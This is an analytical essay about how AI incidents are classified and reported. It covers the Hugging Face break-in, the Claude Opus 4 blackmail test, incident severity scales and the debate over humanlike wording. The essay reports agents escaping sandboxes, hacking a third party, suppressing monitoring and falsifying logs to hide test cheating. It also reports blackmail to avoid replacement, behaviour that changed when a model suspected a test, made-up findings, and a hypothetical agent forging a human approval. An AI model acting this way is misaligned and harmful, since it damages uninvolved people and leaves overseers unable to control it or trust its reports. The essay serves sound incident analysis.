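Critics had made the same accusation against Anthropic eight months earlier. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and called this the first reported case of its kind.

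Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. One of them, Dan Tentler, doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Meta published such models, so he had an interest too.

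Anthropic had exaggerated at least one figure. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. But the report also included facts that an advertisement would leave out. Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

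Anthropic anticipated the question of why it builds such models, and answered that the same abilities help defenders and that its own analysts had used Claude in the investigation. But when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack on it with Anthropic's models, they refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

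The two disclosures differ most in how far outsiders could check them. Hugging Face published its own records, the maker of the software store confirmed the flaws the agents had used, and METR and Redwood read the transcripts. In November 2025, critics of Anthropic had little to check except Anthropic's own account, so their doubts were more reasonable than doubts that the Hugging Face attack was real. Still, a lack of published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic made anything up.

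### California's complaint

Bonta's lawsuit turned the criticism of OpenAI's candour into a legal claim that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

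OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is partly true, since Anthropic checked its records after the attack and found three cases in which its models had done something similar. But if every laboratory knew of the problem, the attack was easier to foresee. Toner had written in July that people in the industry had long expected such an incident.

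The public record supports Bonta more strongly on foreseeability than on deception. Staff saw agents get around their restrictions in May, June and early July, so a further attempt was predictable, even if an attack on Hugging Face was not. To show deception, he would presumably need to identify promises that were misleading when OpenAI made them. The phrase "highly isolated environment" might qualify, since some of OpenAI's staff had reason to doubt it. But nobody has shown that the people who wrote the statement knew what those staff knew.

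Bonta also cited OpenAI's own announcement in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company lawyer could conclude that publishing less would have been safer, but the public first heard of the 80 alleged losses of control from OpenAI's opponent in court because OpenAI had not published them itself.

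## How can the public tell a test from an accident, and a small accident from a large one?

California alleges more than 80 losses of control. These could include experiments that went as planned, near misses and real accidents, and the number alone doesn't show how many there were of each. Readers of AI news have had trouble telling these apart for years. Three of the best-known AI stories spread in versions that resembled film plots, although none involved an accident.

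### Three stories that sounded like films

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook described chatbots they had trained to bargain over books, hats and balls. They gave each bot different values for the items and awarded it points for the deal it got. When two bots practised on each other, they earned no points for writing proper English, and their messages turned into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable.

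About six weeks later, news sites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language, and some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes corrected the story within days. Four years later the claim was circulating again, and USA Today published another fact-check.

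In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its human operator sometimes forbade a strike, which kept it from earning points, so in the simulation it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to send orders. The society published the story in its conference summary, in a section whose heading was a question about whether Skynet was already here.

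The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. On 2 June, a day or so after the story went viral, the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The correction was unusually quick and came from Hamilton himself, and several outlets amended their articles. But people who had already read the original story had no reason to look for an update. Hamilton also maintained that the outcome was plausible, so even people who saw the correction could reasonably keep worrying about it.

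The third story was about a test that did take place. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a document describing how it had tested the model. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. It could read emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The testers set up the scenario so that the model could do little but accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair. It made the threat in 84% of runs, even when its replacement was supposed to share its values. When the testers gave it more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

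Anthropic disclosed from the start that the engineer and the affair were invented. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, left that out, though the summary beneath it mentioned "a fictional test". Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, complained that such headlines read like science fiction and presented design flaws as cunning. *Open the pod bay doors, Claude* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), named after a line addressed to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, argued that language models play whatever part their situation suggests, and that their training data includes plenty of science fiction. If so, fiction influenced both what the model wrote and how people understood it.

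The facts in the blackmail story were right, so no one had to retract it, and people who saw only the headline never received a correction. Anthropic bears some responsibility for how the story spread. A member of its alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. That aim helps explain why the scenario resembled a thriller, but it doesn't make the result false.

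### Thought experiments, staged tests, near misses and incidents

A thought experiment is reasoning about what a system might do, without running it. In a staged test, people run a real model under conditions they have arranged, often to provoke bad behaviour. A near miss is an event that could have harmed someone but didn't, while an incident causes harm.

People can sort most stories by asking whether anyone ran a real system and whether it could reach anything that belonged to someone else. Nobody ran Hamilton's drone, while Facebook's bots and Claude Opus 4 were real systems. However, the bots could only message each other, and the model could only threaten a fictional man.

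One event can be both a test and an incident, as the break-in at Hugging Face was. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes two similar cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). After the break-in, Anthropic checked its records and found that it had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. During one exercise, Claude published a software package that then ran on 15 computers belonging to people uninvolved in the test.

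The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported the other case in August 2026. It had deliberately allowed internet access. An agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer realized the identities were fake and refused. The institute found no evidence of harm, so this was a near miss, but the maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to take part.

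Organisations that count AI incidents define them differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. It also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. The security company Enkrypt AI records researchers' demonstrations in its *Agent Incident Registry* but never counts them as harm. The OECD's own monitor has applied the word "harm" loosely. In *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), it labelled an article about a surge in loss-of-control events an incident, partly because it counted cyberattacks as "injury to persons". Readers should check whether a rising total includes staged tests before worrying about it.

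### Why "it was only a test" can mislead

Car makers crash cars on purpose, without hurting anyone, to learn how the cars perform in a collision. These tests don't measure how often drivers crash. Likewise, the 84% is how often Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in one unusual test scenario, not how often it blackmails its users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs warn in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend) can produce behaviour that may never occur in ordinary use. They argue that researchers also need evidence from real use.

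A company can use the same limitation to dismiss a result that ought to worry people. The model in a staged test is often the one customers will use, and they may give it access to real email. Explaining why a model wrote a threat is useful for preventing the next one, but The Next Web (2026) points out that someone who receives a blackmail letter is no better off if the AI was only playing a part.

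A staged test can also make a model look safer than it is. In a follow-up study in June 2025, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the scenario was real. The model used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. But the gap is a reason to be cautious about good results, including Anthropic's announcement that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on this evaluation. Training may have removed the behaviour, or it may only have taught the models to handle scenarios that resemble the test.

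In the case of the 15 computers, confusion about what was real contributed to the harm. According to IST, Claude noted in its reasoning that its plan would be an attack and "not okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. A developer that tells the public "it was only a test" should therefore be able to explain how the test was isolated from everyone else and how it knows the isolation worked.

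### The nuclear scale

People who know that an event was real still need to know how serious it was. Nuclear regulators have a public scale for this, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990, after several accidents attracted worldwide attention. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

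| Level | Official name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | An event with no safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor weakening of a plant's safety measures |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Davis-Besse, United States, 2002 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
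| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) tells officials to rate an event in three ways and use the highest rating. One of the three is based on the event's effects on people and the environment. For large accidents, officials measure these effects by the amount of radioactive material released instead of the dose people received, because a good evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident.

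Ratings on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale also depend on damage to the barriers inside the plant. This is why the core melt at Three Mile Island is rated Level 5, although the containment building kept most of the radioactive material in.

Finally, they consider "defence in depth", the layers of protection that are supposed to stop one failure from becoming an accident. This criterion lets them rate near misses. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where operators had made a dangerous mistake in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Nobody was harmed, but the event received a 3, the highest rating for an event without actual consequences. Officials can add a level, up to that limit, if they find an aggravating cause such as a poor safety culture.

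### How Fukushima went from 5 to 7

In the days after the 2011 tsunami, Japanese authorities issued eight separate ratings for events at Fukushima Daiichi and a neighbouring plant (World Nuclear News, *Fukushima moved to Level 7*, 2011). On 18 March they provisionally rated the damage to Daiichi's reactor cores at Level 5 (Dalton, *Fukushima Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, 2011). On 12 April they treated three reactors as a single accident and raised the rating to Level 7.

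Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the higher rating to new data on the amount of radiation released, not to any change at the plant. IAEA (2011) reported early signs of recovery there on the same day. But on a scale with tenfold steps, a rise of two levels looks like a hundredfold increase in severity. The American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* describes how the announcement raised questions about whether the accident was getting worse and whether it was as dangerous as Chernobyl. Japan's industry ministry (METI) had tried to answer the comparison in advance by stating near the top of its *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) that the release was about 10% of Chernobyl's.

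The manual recommends giving a provisional rating early and explaining any later change, and the ministry did both. But the provisional rating was a single number that proved far too low. It gave false reassurance for more than three weeks, while officials were also withholding fallout forecasts and TEPCO was avoiding the word "meltdown". Correcting it then caused too much alarm. The uncertainty was already apparent, because France's nuclear regulator had publicly put the accident at Level 6 on 15 March. A rating of "at least Level 5, and possibly 7" would have been more accurate and made the eventual rise less of a shock.

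### What critics dislike about it

Fukushima also exposed a problem at the top of the scale. A tenfold difference in severity is supposed to move an accident up one level, but Fukushima and Chernobyl share a rating because there is no Level 8. In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed that regulators calculate an accident's magnitude from the radioactivity released, as seismologists calculate an earthquake's from its energy. That would separate the two disasters and leave less to officials' judgement. But the scale could then no longer rate an event like Davis-Besse, which released no radioactivity.

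Another weakness is that each country rates its own events, and a government may benefit from a low rating. The manual warns against using ratings to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because countries report minor events differently. It also excludes sabotage and other malicious acts. An AI version with the same exclusion would leave out hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage, which Anthropic reported in 2025.

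### What the AI scales measure

No AI scale has the official standing of INES. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposed sorting events by severity, with separate terms for actual harm (incident, serious incident, disaster) and possible harm (hazard, serious hazard). Later proposals measure different things.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* measures harm that has already happened. It rates each event in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, using five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". A language model assigns the ratings based on news and other reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the tool, reported spot-checks suggesting that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now says the model agrees with expert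 consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which adapted an earlier version of these categories, sets the top level at more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Because so much of the scale is reserved for disasters, most events fall near the bottom. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used a different scale with a similar result. It placed 96% of self-driving incidents in the two lowest groups, so the severity ratings did little to distinguish them.

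IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception, resisting shutdown and obtaining resources without permission, and measures them on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any of them, and Level 1 that they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, Level 3 a consistent pattern, Level 4 widespread cases, concealment or measurable harm, and Level 5 a breakdown of control that nobody can correct. IST put the summer's events involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2, and complained that other commentators had been either very alarmist or too dismissive.

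METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* measures how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 44 events it lists, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

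In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) instead classify events by who needs to know about them. Some events need an international response, some warrant an alert, and other countries can ignore the rest. When they tried this method on ten cases, they found that harm scales handled cumulative damage badly. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised fake images of people an hour, yet the case reached only Level 3 out of 5 in any single category, and the scale had no way to combine categories.

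### One near miss, two ratings

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent can prepare commands, but an engineer has to approve them. One night it falls behind schedule, finds an engineer's password in a shared file, approves its own command and records the approval as hers. The command would cut power to 40,000 homes and a hospital. Ten minutes before it takes effect, another engineer happens to look at the queue and cancels it.

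On MIT's scale, this event is Negligible in all 13 categories because nobody lost power, so it gets the same rating as an agent's misspelling of a street name would.

The incident is at least Level 2 on IST's scale, since the agent was in real use and showed two of the warning signs by obtaining access it wasn't supposed to have and creating a false record. The false record might even justify Level 4, which includes "evidence of strategic concealment". It is unclear from IST's brief definition whether one such feature is enough. IST's own ratings suggest it isn't, because IST chose Level 2 for the agent with the fake identities even though that agent showed three warning signs at once, which is another feature of Level 4.

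The MIT rating could have been several levels higher if the second engineer had stepped away, even though the agent would have done the same thing. An incident in which a tired engineer typed the wrong command and a colleague caught it would also have been rated Negligible, but the company would have learned nothing alarming about its agent.

The event is hard to rank because its importance lies mostly in what it suggests about the future, which Slovic called signal value. Estimating that takes guesswork. The hospital's generators might have worked, and the outage might have lasted five minutes. The forged approval might be a fluke, or the agent might forge one whenever it falls behind. The company would have to rerun the situation many times to find out, so any rating it gave the next morning could change as much as Fukushima's did. A nuclear inspector can count the remaining layers of protection,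 but here the agent was stopped only because a colleague happened to look at a screen.

INES would limit such an event to Level 3, so no near miss outranks a serious accident. Gomez and colleagues would probably issue an alert if other companies used the same agent. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to argue in advance that a system does not threaten national security, and then to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument, regardless of the damage. If the developer had claimed that no command could go through without human approval, the forged approval would have disproved that claim, and the developer would have to report the event even though the power stayed on.

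The company could give the public separate ratings for harm and warning, such as "Harm: none. Warning: serious, because the agent bypassed human approval and 30 other companies use it." People could still disagree about which rating matters more, but a hospital manager would know that her patients had been safe and that she should ask whether her supplier uses the agent.

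## Should a report say that an AI "went rogue"?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, many journalists wrote that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* reported that a model "went rogue and hacked the firm Hugging Face on its own". NPR ran an Associated Press story with the phrase in its headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026).

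The phrase gets one important fact right, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But "went" suggests a moment when an obedient machine turned on its makers, as Skynet does in *Terminator 2* after becoming self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. OpenAI's agents had no such moment, and the company's staff had seen them getting around restrictions since May. "Rogue" also leaves out whoever was supposed to be supervising. Newspapers called Nick Leeson a rogue trader after he bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. He had acted without permission, but the bank had let him settle his own trades, which made his losses easy to hide.

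A company loses nothing by dropping the phrase "went rogue". "Our agents broke into Hugging Face during a test" is almost as short and more informative. It is harder to decide what to do about anthropomorphic language in general, meaning wording that gives a machine human traits, such as wanting or deciding. Some critics would remove all of it from reports about AI, including words for goals and plans.

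### Patel's three civilizations

Three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story for a general audience in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026). He described three "secret AI civilizations" that had risen and fallen inside OpenAI, and compared two agents that coordinated the others to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found each other's messages, and that a few hours of failure had probably felt to them like a week.

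The next day Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called the essay "dangerously misleading". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, agreed and reprinted most of Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). As reprinted there, Seth argued that the essay's language distracts people from the lax isolation and testing that let the attack happen, makes them misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights or welfare by suggesting that agents can suffer or die.

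The economist Christian Catalini put the first objection more bluntly, writing that the model "did not want to escape" and that people should look instead at the race between AI companies, which rewards them for neglecting security (quoted in Wright (2026), *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*). This is only partly fair to Patel, who did describe human failures. He wrote that OpenAI had accidentally given its models impossible tasks and had apparently "gotten lazy" about checking for cheating. But his opening paragraph is about a conspiracy of machines that humans failed to notice, and many people will remember the civilizations rather than the neglected checks.

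Seth's second objection is stronger. Someone who pictures Alexander the Great will look for ambition or a wish for independence, but the investigators found agents trying to pass a test. Seth's own explanation is misleading too. He wrote that agents do what their code tells them to, "just as water finds its way down a slope". But no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, and the comparison with water doesn't explain why agents falsified records or why a few declined to take part. If a company repeated Seth's explanation, people might be falsely reassured that an engineer could delete a faulty line of code. The behaviour came from training, and nobody knows how to remove it so neatly.

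The third objection depends on whether the agents experience anything, which scientists and philosophers haven't settled. Seth is sure they don't, whereas some of his opponents think nobody knows. An incident report doesn't need to take a side, but saying that an agent "died" or "sacrificed itself" does so. Those words also make the event harder to follow, because a person who sacrifices herself loses her life, whereas the same model keeps running in thousands of other agents after one agent's run ends. "The agent used up its remaining time helping others" describes the behaviour without implying that there was a victim.

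Patel later defended himself in an addendum, arguing that if an alien species had behaved this way, he would have called it a civilization without hesitation, and that the agents themselves used the word "collective". The agents' vocabulary is weak evidence because they learned to write from human text. A careful reporter can quote their words without adopting them. For example, a reporter can say that one agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but calling the agent "giddy" is a guess about what it experienced.

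### What the press guidance recommends

On 23 September the AP Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told them to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical claims. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs clearly think, and that a definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes a machine that can solve famous mathematical problems. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving.

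All three work for companies that profit when people think highly of AI, but a person's employer doesn't reliably predict their view. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) contrasts Shevlin with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a fellow philosopher at Google DeepMind, who wants researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing". At OpenAI, Sam Altman insists that the technology is a tool, while one of his researchers argues that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future.

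The AP's four verbs express different kinds of claims. "The agent felt trapped" describes an experience that no log can confirm. "The agent wanted the password" may mean only that it kept searching until it found the password, which a log can confirm. A rule against both verbs is easy to remember, but it excludes useful information as well as speculation.

The AP's advice on what to include is better. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the AP wants journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Readers learn none of this from "went rogue". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the stylebook's entry on AI agents, new in May, also tells journalists to explain what a particular agent is for.

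In her 22 October *Columbia Journalism Review* column, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password was just a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. She argues that when journalists borrow the companies' humanlike descriptions of AI, they make it harder to hold the companies accountable for design flaws.

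Her story usefully counters the Alexander the Great comparison, but it makes the break-in sound too harmless. The child was a guest using the hotel's internet, whereas the agents were intruders. She also attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". Even though she is arguing against humanlike wording, she found it quickest to explain an agent by comparing it to a person.

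### When words for goals are accurate

The blogger Sean Goedecke makes the fullest case for such comparisons in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026). He uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program. A spectator could say it is multiplying numbers or trying to protect its king. Both are true, but only the second helps the spectator anticipate the next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because that predicts its behaviour, without claiming that it has an inner life. People already do this with companies when they say that Amazon "wants" a bigger share of a market.

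The Hugging Face attack shows why a report may need words that describe an AI's purpose. Without them, it would be very hard to report METR and Redwood's finding that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to make their cheating look honest. The purpose also affects the remedy. If the agents had been after the answers, OpenAI could have solved the problem by storing the answers somewhere safer, but most of the agents didn't need them. A statement that agents "accessed external systems" would leave all of this out.

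Flat wording can also make a loss of control sound routine. The hedge fund investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes with approval, mocked the idea of civilizations and wrote that the agents "literally just wrote text files" and folder names to a shared drive. He was right about the mechanism, and he blamed OpenAI for its poor security. But his summary of the message board leaves out that hundreds of agents used those files to organise an attack on another company. Shevlin calls this danger "insufficient anthropomorphism". People who think of an agent as a mere tool will expect it to be more passive and less capable than it is, and may supervise it too loosely.

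Goedecke claims too much when he writes that a humanlike picture "explains everything out of the box". He counts both the agents that cooperated and the agents that refused as evidence for it, but OpenAI couldn't have used a theory that fits both to predict which to expect. A narrow description of a goal, such as "The agents were trying to pass the test", is easier to defend because it rules out some behavior, and an investigator can check it against what the agents did once they had the answers.

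A report that attributes a goal to an agent should give the evidence for it. An agent's written reasoning isn't enough by itself. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models hints that changed their answers and found that the models often didn't mention the hints in their reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, agents wrote about fooling the scorer and some then falsified their logs, so their actions matched their reasoning. "The agents' messages and altered logs suggest that they were trying to hide how they had cheated" is longer than "the agents were cunning", but it lets readers judge how strong the company's evidence is.

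Goedecke also denies that humanlike wording excuses the company. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, he argues, people would blame OpenAI without needing proof that interns are mindless. He complains that *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Salvaggio, 2026), an essay the *Columbia Journalism Review* column recommends, treats whether the model is mindless and whether the company is to blame as one question. Goedecke is right logically. Researchers can test whether people who read humanlike wording do keep blaming the company.

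### What humanlike wording did to readers

Hou, Hao and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to read one of five packets of published articles, each packet several pages long. Two packets were about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and differed only in their wording. In the humanlike version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another two packets, about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, differed in the same way. The fifth, which the researchers called Doomsday, warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

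Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers tracked 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will match human doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. They collected 900 responses and kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 were in the four wording groups and 97 were in the Doomsday group.

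They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 for an effect means the results are ten times as likely if the text changed people's views as if it didn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there was no meaningful effect, rather than just failing to find one.

| Comparison | Evidence of an effect | Evidence of little or no effect | Inconclusive |
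|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike or plain wording, both technologies together | 0 outcomes | 12 | 1 |
| Humanlike or plain wording, language models only | 1 (weak) | 7 | 5 |
| Humanlike or plain wording, recommendation systems only | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Before and after the Doomsday packet | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Humanlike wording made little or no immediate difference. Its one weak effect, in descriptions of language models, was on people's views about whether AI will match human teachers. When people wrote about a chatbot after reading about language models, the humanlike version didn't lead them to use more humanlike terms than the other version did (the Bayes factor was about 18 in favour of no difference).

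After reading the Doomsday packet, people thought AI was worse for society than they had before (a Bayes factor of 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of about 37). The first result is hard to dismiss, but the second is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and the Doomsday group had no comparison group. Still, the experiment shows that several pages of sufficiently alarming text can change people's opinions of AI in one sitting.

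These results count against the claim that humanlike wording makes people excuse companies. For both kinds of AI, people who read the humanlike version held developers just as responsible for harm as people who read the plain version did. *AI needs a new vocabulary*, Davis's column for a newspaper trade magazine, claims that such wording can exaggerate the threat, and the results are less helpful on that point. For language models, the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive, even for the Doomsday packet. That fear may be hard to shift in one sitting, or the group may have been too small to show a change.

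Hou and colleagues also tested milder language than an incident tends to attract. Their texts were neutral explanations that used words like "think" and "behave" for models, and none described an agent escaping. They counted only people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, while many people who hear about an incident read only a headline. They warn that repeated exposure over months might have an effect that they couldn't detect in one session. Even so, their result resembles Carpenter's finding that Americans oppose "killer robots" about as much as "autonomous weapons".

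Hou and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and colleagues also found that humanlike descriptions didn't change how much people trusted an AI system. Bender, a linguist, is one of the best-known opponents of such language, and she and Inie still advise against it. Their advice is consistent with this result, because a description can be inaccurate without changing anyone's opinion in a survey. But a company shouldn't expect to calm people by replacing "decided" with "generated". A true account of a break-in will alarm some people whichever verb it uses, so the company may as well choose the verb that fits the evidence.

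### One break-in, three sentences

A company in OpenAI's position could describe the attack in humanlike language:

> Our AI went rogue, escaped from its test and hacked Hugging Face because it was desperate to win.

This wording is easy to follow and makes clear that the AI did something its makers hadn't intended. But it also attributes desperation to the AI, which nobody has observed. It describes many agents as one character and leaves out everyone at the company. A legislator who read it would probably ask how to restrain a desperate machine.

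A purely technical sentence might be:

> During an evaluation, sandboxed processes obtained external network access, and unauthorised commands were executed on third-party infrastructure.

Every word of the sentence is defensible, and a security engineer would understand it, but most other people would not realise that anyone had broken into anything. Readers can't tell from it whose processes these were, who the third party was or whether anyone had meant this to happen. It omits the company as completely as the humanlike version did, so a description that avoids giving the machine human traits can still leave out the people involved.

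It takes more words to name both what the agents did and what people decided:

> While taking a hacking test, our agents got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. We had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Two weeks earlier, our staff had seen agents misusing one of our systems and let testing continue.

People can now see that the agents did the hacking and that the company had chances to prevent it. The verbs "got onto", "used" and "break into" describe what the agents did, and nothing in the passage describes what they felt. A journalist can shorten the first sentence to a headline without making it false. But the company can write this only if it knows about the earlier warning and is willing to admit it. On the day of its first statement, OpenAI could have mentioned the reduced safeguards but perhaps not the decision its staff had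 made in June.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, similarly advise writers to describe what people build or use a system to do, to present people as the ones who act, and to avoid flattering metaphors about thinking. They admit that the results can be longer and clumsy. A writer who applied the second rule strictly to this case might write "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face", but that suggests a company deliberately attacked a rival's computers, which would be too alarming in a different way. The AI researcher Matthew Kenney, whom Hurley quotes, did better when he wrote that OpenAI "built a system that hacked" Hugging Face.

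Some journalists described the company's role as well as the AI's, even while using the word "rogue". Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, called the models rogue but added that they had acted "without OpenAI employees’ direction, oversight, or, for several days, even awareness". The last few words make it clear that someone should have been watching. Washenko's (2026) headline, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, covers both roles in one line by starting with the company's failures.

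### Should a spokesperson mention *The Terminator*?

Somebody will probably ask whether this is Skynet, no matter how a company words its statement. The spokesperson could use the comparison, reject it or ignore it.

The columnist Matthew Yglesias argues for using Terminator analogies in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). He points out that the danger in the films arises because the military gives Skynet the task of defending the country, and Skynet concludes that people are the threat. In the second film, Skynet fights back when its operators try to switch it off. The androids carrying shotguns have little to do with the danger. Yglesias thinks this is a fair introduction to the problem of building a powerful machine that does what its makers intend, and that far more people will watch a film than read a philosopher's book on the subject. When someone asks an AI safety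 researcher if their job is about the Terminator, he suggests answering "Basically!" and then explaining which part of the film is relevant.

Yglesias acknowledges that many people who work on AI risk dislike the comparison to *The Terminator*. Others think it frightens people about the wrong thing. He cites a BBC article that compared the film's effect on opinions of AI to the effect of *Jaws* on opinions of sharks, and in which a Facebook researcher, Edward Grefenstette, said the film's scenario was not going to happen. Yglesias replies that critics spend too much time on whether a computer could control a body, when Skynet, the film's AI, did its damage by launching missiles.

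His argument suits someone who wants strangers to take an interest in a future danger. A spokesperson has to explain one event that has already happened, and most of the film doesn't apply to it. The agents at OpenAI did resemble Skynet in pursuing a task in a way nobody intended, but a spokesperson can easily say that without mentioning the film. Comparing them to Skynet also brings up the extermination of humanity, and the spokesperson would then have to explain that this part doesn't apply.

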